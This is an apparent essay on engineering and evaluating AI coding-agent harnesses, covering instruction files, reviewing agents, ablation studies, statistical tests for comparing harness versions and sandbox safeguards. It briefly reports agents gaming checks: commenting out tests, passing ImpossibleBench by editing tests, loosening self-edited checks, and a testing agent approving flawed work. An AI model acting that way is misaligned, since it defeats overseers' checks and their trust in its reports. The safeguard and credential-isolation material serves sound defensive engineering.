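OpenAI's product and Bun had expert teams with nearly unlimited access to models. Zaninotto (2026) looked more broadly in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, auditing 246 open-source repositories and reading 57 publications for the software company Marmelab. The audit covers self-described harnesses and large, popular projects that contain one, so it describes enthusiasts better than it describes ordinary teams.

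Of the 20 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), Zaninotto classifies eight as standalone agents, six as collections, five as building blocks and one as an orchestrator. The collections include sets of skills, which are instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The building blocks include claude-mem, a memory tool. Seven of the 20 date from 2026. The categories are rough, since Zaninotto counts Hermes Agent as a collection but Zheng and colleagues tested it as a harness.

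Stars measure interest rather than benefit. As evidence of benefit, Zaninotto cites a comparison of eight harnesses running one model on the same 25 tasks, in which success ranged from 68% to 88%, and calls it about the only thing anyone has properly measured. But Gloaguen and colleagues had already run controlled tests of instruction files, and the comparison is weaker evidence than Zaninotto suggests. The best and worst harnesses differed by five tasks. If all eight were equally good, with a 78% chance of passing each task, the gap would typically be five or six. Agents consistently pass or consistently fail many tasks, so chance alone would normally produce a smaller gap, but 25 tasks are still too few to rank eight harnesses.

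What teams do most often isn't what has the best evidence behind it:

| Practice | How common it is | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Very common and growing fast | They change conduct, but pass rates hardly move |
| Deterministic checks during a session | Böckeler has seen few teams use them | Fewer flaws, in tests by the tools' promoters |
| Reviewing agents | Very common, according to Böckeler | Sumner gives examples of bugs caught, without a comparison |
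| Scheduled cleanup | OpenAI and Böckeler describe it | Their own impressions |

*The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the number of AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026. It also points out that nothing makes agents follow them. Instruction files are probably popular because anyone can write one in a few minutes, whereas writing a good check for a rule takes some thought about what the rule means.

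In *Audit your Agent files*, Osmani (2026) recommends reviewing an agent's configuration every few weeks, because models and harnesses improve while old instructions remain. Böckeler advises newcomers to start with no additions, so they learn what the harness already does well. This is sensible, and it also gives a team a baseline for judging each addition.

### From inspecting output to improving the system

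Sumner's habit of changing the process instead of the code is an example of what Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, calls working "on the loop". A person "in the loop" inspects and corrects the agent's output, while a person "on the loop" changes the harness so that the agent produces better output. For example, if the web shop's agent writes a database query into a page, a reviewer in the loop moves the query to `services/`, while a reviewer on the loop adds the lint check.

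Morris mainly argues that agents produce code faster than people can inspect it. Improving the harness should help most with mistakes that recur. If a check takes an hour to write and each violation takes a reviewer ten minutes, the check makes up for that hour at the sixth violation. For a mistake that happens once, correcting the code is quicker. Morris offers no measurements, and the two cases above show only that this way of working is possible.

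As a further step, Morris proposes that agents recommend improvements to their own harness, and that teams eventually let some of these take effect automatically. The risk is that an agent that can edit its own checks can hide a failure by loosening the check, much as agents in ImpossibleBench passed tests by editing them. Changes that weaken a check should therefore need a person's approval, even if new checks can be added without it.

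People who work on the loop still have to decide which output to read. Böckeler considers how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake could do, and how easily someone would notice it. For example, a wrong American date would be easy to miss because it still looks valid.

People remain responsible for these decisions. Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried the program by hand and compared much of the code with the original. Even then, Sumner didn't consider the port ready for release.

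In the SE Radio interview, Böckeler describes organisations that press developers to produce more with agents and then blame them when something breaks. She thinks people should be accountable for what their agents produce, but only if their employer gives them the time and incentives to check it. An engineer with 2,300 new lines a day can't vouch for each one, but the engineer, or whoever set that pace, can still be held responsible for deciding which lines go unread.

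## How can a team tell whether another wrapper helps?

Adding lint checks, reviewing agents or scheduled cleanups to a working harness uses more tokens or time. Teams often keep these additions because the agent seems to behave better afterwards. That impression is unreliable, because an agent that failed a task yesterday may pass it today with nothing changed.

### A rule for every mistake, or the smallest harness that works

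Hashimoto adds to the wrapper whenever an agent makes a mistake. Every line in the AGENTS.md of Ghostty, Hashimoto's terminal program, responds to something an agent did wrong, and Hashimoto reports that the file stopped almost all of those mistakes. Osmani calls this approach a ratchet. If an agent comments out a test and someone merges the change by accident, Osmani adds a line to AGENTS.md, a script that searches each change for disabled tests, and an instruction for the reviewing agent to reject them.

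The ratchet is attractive because every safeguard addresses a failure that happened in that project, but a useless safeguard looks the same as a working one. If nobody comments out a test for the next three months, any of the three additions might be responsible, or none of them.

An engineer at Anthropic argues for the smallest harness that works. Each component is built on the assumption that the model can't do something on its own. That assumption may be wrong from the start, or it may stop being true with the next model.

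These positions differ less than they seem to. Osmani also removes a rule once a better model makes it redundant, and Anthropic's engineer kept the components that helped. They differ mainly on the burden of proof. The ratchet keeps a component until a test shows that it is redundant, whereas the minimal approach adds one only after a test shows that the agent needs it.

### What engineers found when they removed parts

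Anthropic's engineer built the harness described earlier, with separate agents for planning, coding and testing. The testing agent operated the application through a browser and graded it against agreed criteria, including 27 for one stage of the video game program. At first it found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times, so a team that adds a reviewing agent may also have to spend time tuning it.

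To simplify this harness, the engineer first cut most of it at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing part had caused this. Removing one component at a time worked better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the coding agent no longer needed to work through one feature at a time, and it built coherently for over two hours without that structure. The engineer kept the planner because applications had fewer features without it.

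The testing agent was unnecessary overhead on tasks Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped on tasks near the limits of the model's ability. In a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

This is a useful account of how to simplify a harness, but it is weak evidence about the individual parts because the model changed from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 during the work and the engineer doesn't report repeated runs.

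Extra agents also tend to bring other improvements. When the same engineer used a grading agent with written criteria for website designs, the first drafts were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria, even before the grader had given any feedback. Some of the benefit therefore came from the criteria, which a team could add to a single agent's prompt at very little cost. A fair test would give the single agent the same criteria and the same budget. The three-agent harness cost over 20 times as much as one agent, so for the same money a team could run the single agent 20 times and keep the best result, provided it had a good way to choose.

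Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* is a popular argument for removing scaffolding. The agent answers questions about company data by writing database queries. Vercel's engineers replaced most of its 17 tools with a shell, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. But they tested only five queries, so the agent succeeded on just one more than before.

The gain in speed is more convincing. The average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and excluding the query that the old version failed, it still fell from about 163 to 62. The step counts are less reliable. The failed query alone took 100 steps, so the old average should be at least 20, but Vercel reports about 12.

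Removing a specialised tool can also make an agent less accurate and more expensive. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) asked agents questions about GitHub issues and pull requests. An agent that queried a database in SQL got every answer right for \$0.51, while one that searched files through a shell got 52.7% right for \$3.34. This is consistent with Vercel's result, because Vercel's agent kept its tool for running SQL and used the shell to read documentation. Goyal also found that five of the expected answers were wrong, which is a good reason to read some of the failures before trusting a score.

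### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Harness makers add components far faster than most teams do. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of those additions over time. They ran the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness. They tested each release twice on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 3,500 attempts in all.

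The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend (p = 0.23). The average number of tokens per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

The harness may still have improved despite the missing trend, since by a rough calculation the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a moderate improvement. Pass rates ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, and the share of tasks on which the agent produced any patch ranged from 52% to 94%. The two runs of a release disagreed on about 12% of tasks. That much noise would typically spread the pass rates of 35 identical releases over about 10 points. The actual spread was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, though the later ones were not consistently better.

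Ben Sghaier and colleagues trace the extra tokens to an opening prompt that grew by 8% and to 18% more model calls per task. These can't explain the whole increase, because even if input grows with the square of the number of calls, 18% more calls would add only about 39%. The rest probably comes from longer tool outputs or from a few very long attempts.

Such a jump can go unnoticed. Version 0.1.5, released a day after version 0.1.4, had the same 26% pass rate but used 52% more tokens. Its rewritten search tools and new way of presenting tool output both passed the project's automated tests, which didn't measure token use.

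Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks and cost more, while releases consisting mainly of fixes cost more without solving more. These fixes were mostly repairs to the harness's own software rather than rules to correct a model's habits, so the result is not strong evidence against the ratchet. Some additions had nothing to do with solving tasks. Version 0.3.0, for example, more than doubled token use and added support for other languages and a new output format, both of which some users presumably wanted. The study covers only one harness and one fairly small model, and a stronger model might have made better use of the new features.

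### Claude Code with parts removed

Liu and Han removed parts of Claude Code and ran it with Claude Opus 5 on their 45 hard tasks:

| Version of Claude Code | Tasks passed, out of 45 | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, three runs | 36, 35, 35 | \$1.83, \$1.51, \$1.60 |
| No file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 | \$1.42, \$1.63 |
| No shell | 34 | \$1.86 |
| Release from a year earlier | 34 | \$0.73 |

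Every altered version came within one task of the unchanged runs. The result without a shell is the most surprising, because the agent could read and edit files but couldn't run tests. It wrote about 10,000 reasoning tokens in a typical attempt, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in the unchanged runs, so it may have compensated by thinking longer. The old release was cheap mainly because it doesn't turn on extended thinking by default. A team could probably get much of that saving by turning extended thinking off.

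Removing one component at a time can make two overlapping components look useless when the agent needs at least one of them. For example, Claude Code can change files with either its editing tools or its shell. It can still edit files if a team removes one of these, but not if the team removes both.

The task set is also too small to rule out a serious loss from removing the shell. The agent passed 34 tasks without the shell, compared with 36 in the first unchanged run. An approximate 95% interval for that difference runs from a gain of 4 percentage points to a loss of 13, or about one task in eight, and few teams would give up the shell if they might lose that much.

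A component's value can also depend on the rest of the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode.

### Six disagreements out of 45

The best way to compare two versions is to run both on the same tasks and look at the tasks that only one of them passes. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help us choose between them.

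Say that a plain harness and one with a new wrapper disagree on 6 of 45 tasks. If the wrapper makes no difference, each of the six is equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The chance that all six favour the same version is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031$$

The factor of 2 is there because either version could be the lucky one. These are the possible results, where p is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the wrapper does nothing:

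| Split of the six tasks | Difference in pass rate | p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 13.3 points | 0.031 |
| 5 to 1 | 8.9 points | 0.22 |
| 4 to 2 | 4.4 points | 0.69 |
| 3 to 3 | 0 points | 1 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the disagreements count as evidence only if they all favour the same setup. Five disagreements are too few even then, since p is 0.0625. Vercel's five queries produced one disagreement, for which p is 1.

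Rerunning an unchanged harness also changes the outcome of about six of these 45 tasks, so a team can judge whether the wrapper helps only by the direction of the disagreements (which setup passed each task), not by their number.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Liu and Han calculate that, at the rate of disagreement they observed, a test on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 447 tasks, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.2 points.

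Such care isn't needed when an effect is very large. In a tight context window, Lewis's package for managing context raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Even if the two versions solved none of the same tasks, which is the least favourable case, p would be about 0.01.

A team can also use a small task set to veto changes. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) searched for cheaper versions of a coding harness but accepted only those that solved at least 14 of 18 tasks, the current version's score. It rejected a version that compacted earlier and used 27% fewer tokens. The next candidate gained one task and lost four, for a total of 11. A 4-to-1 split has a p-value of 0.375, so the rule may have discarded a harmless saving. That is acceptable if avoiding failures matters much more than saving tokens, but the result doesn't show that the rejected version was worse.

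### How many attempts are enough?

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much luck affects a score. They ran 12 setups ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the ten scores for a single setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model always pick its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation.

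On one Django task, a small difference in wording led one run of a model to fail and another run of the same model to succeed. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one wrote that it would search for a class, and the other that it would check the source code. The first looked in a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and fixed the problem.

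For an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each version typically needs 2 full runs if the improvement is 5 points, 9 if it is 2 points and 36 if it is 1 point. Those figures assume 500 tasks. For other sizes, a rough formula is

$$\text{attempts per version} \approx \frac{7.8\,f}{\delta^2}$$

where $f$ is the flip rate between reruns and $\delta$ is the true difference in pass rate. (The 7.8 comes from requiring the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors.) With the flip rate of 13% that Liu and Han found on their hard tasks, a team needs about 100 attempts per version to detect a difference of 10 points, 410 for 5 points and 2,500 for 2 points. Very small task sets need somewhat more than this.

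The team could use the 410 attempts to run 410 tasks once each or 45 tasks about nine times each. More tasks are better if the team has them, because repeating the same 45 shows only whether the wrapper helps on those 45.

Because success depends partly on luck, simply trying again can also improve results. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A wrapper that costs five times as much to run should therefore beat five plain attempts, not just one. This comparison somewhat favours retrying, because a team without hidden tests can't always tell which attempt succeeded.

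### A test from start to finish

Imagine that a team's agent sometimes stops with part of a request missing, and the team is considering a reviewing agent. A reasonable test would go like this:

1. Define the failure so that two people would count it the same way. "The patch omits something the request asked for" will do, but "the code is sloppy" won't. Count how often it happens now. If it affects 8% of tasks, even a perfect reviewer can't add more than 8 points by fixing it.
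2. Fix the model and the tasks. Old requests from the team's own repository are ideal, starting from the code as it was then, with the developers' tests hidden. Turn off automatic updates too, since a new release of the harness could arrive halfway through.
3. Change one component. If the reviewer works from a checklist, put the same checklist in the plain agent's prompt.
4. Run both versions at least twice, alternating between them so that any change at the model's provider affects both.
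5. Compare the results task by task, for the named failure as well as the pass rate.
6. Record the cost, any harmful actions and the minutes that people spent.

In an invented example, each version runs twice on 100 tasks, and the average pass rate is 70% without the reviewer and 74% with it. With a flip rate of 13%, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in eight. The evidence is clearer for the named failure, which occurs in at least one run on 16 tasks without the reviewer and on 4 tasks with it. Thirteen tasks have the failure only without the reviewer and one has it only with the reviewer, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

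The reviewer evidently does its job, but it may still not be worth having. If it adds \$0.60 and two minutes of reading to every task, and really does raise the pass rate by 4 points, then each additional solved task costs

$$\frac{\$0.60}{0.04} = \$15 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2\text{ minutes}}{0.04} = 50\text{ minutes}$$

Fifty minutes of a developer's time probably costs more than the tokens do. Vats and Golev similarly point out that steps in which an agent does nothing useful take little compute, but a person supervising the agent has to read them to make sure they did no harm.

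Teams that test many wrappers will sometimes get a good result by luck. If each useless wrapper has a 5% chance of looking helpful, a team that tries five of them has a 23% chance of being fooled at least once. Repeating the winning comparison on new tasks is a simple protection against this. The test also needs repeating when the model changes, at least for the most expensive wrappers.

### Safeguards against rare accidents

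This procedure doesn't work for a safeguard against rare, severe harm. Suppose an agent would destroy something irreplaceable once in 10,000 tasks. In a test on 45 tasks, it would almost certainly destroy nothing, with or without the safeguard. Even 450 attempts without an accident would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 150, because the 95% upper limit after zero events in $n$ attempts is about $3/n$.

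The team should test the safeguard by issuing a dangerous action through the harness in a disposable copy of the system and checking whether it is blocked. It should try several routes to the same harm, such as a direct command, a script and a web request, since a rule that blocks one often misses another. It should also run ordinary work through the safeguard and count what gets blocked by mistake. Anthropic tested its approval classifier on both dangerous actions and ordinary work.

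Staged accidents show whether a safeguard works but not how often the team will need it. For that, the team has to make an estimate. If an accident would cost \$50,000 and happens once in 10,000 tasks, a safeguard that stops 90% of such accidents is worth

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.9 \times \$50{,}000 = \$4.50$$

per task. The accident rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so this is only good for catching obvious mismatches, such as a \$20 review of every spelling fix. And if the accident would end the business, the average cost is the wrong thing to calculate.

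A safeguard can therefore be worth keeping even if it lowers the pass rate. In the tests on Terminal-Bench, a strict sandbox lowered the pass rate by several points, but a team with customer data on the same machine as the agent may accept that drop.

### Aids to ability and enforced limits

Planners, context resets and reminders to run the tests help the model do something it does badly alone, so a better model can make them redundant, as Opus 4.5 did with Anthropic's context resets. A larger context window can do the same, as it did with Lewis's package.

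A sandbox without network access, or a login that can't delete anything, enforces a limit on what the agent can do, however capable the model is. A higher average pass rate is no reason to remove that limit. It may matter even more with a more capable model, which can do more with any access it finds.

Anthropic followed this reasoning when it redesigned its hosted agents. In the old design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the access tokens, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read them. Limiting the tokens' permissions would have reduced the danger, but Anthropic thought this relied on another assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, so it moved the tokens out of the agent's reach. Setup software now connects the repository before the agent starts, and a separate program fetches other credentials from a vault and makes the outside calls itself.

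*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar choice for Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, and permanent credentials did the reverse, so Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software that runs it. Vaykhansky and Shaket likewise expect abilities to move into the model while permissions and sandboxes remain separate. All three companies sell products built this way, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them, because a token that the agent can't reach is safe from it whichever model is running.

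Some components have features of both limits and aids. An approval classifier enforces a limit but relies on a model's judgement, which could get better or worse with a new model, so the team should repeat the staged accidents whenever the model changes. A line in AGENTS.md that prohibits deleting branches on the server works only if the agent obeys it, even though it is worded as a limit. A hook that makes the agent run the tests before it finishes is enforced, but its purpose is better code, so the team can judge it by pass rate and cost like any other aid.

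Limits can also become outdated, usually because the project has changed. A build may start to need an internet address that the sandbox blocks, or the team may retire the database that a rule protects. Those are good reasons to change a limit, but an agent going a few hundred tasks without trying to cross it is not.
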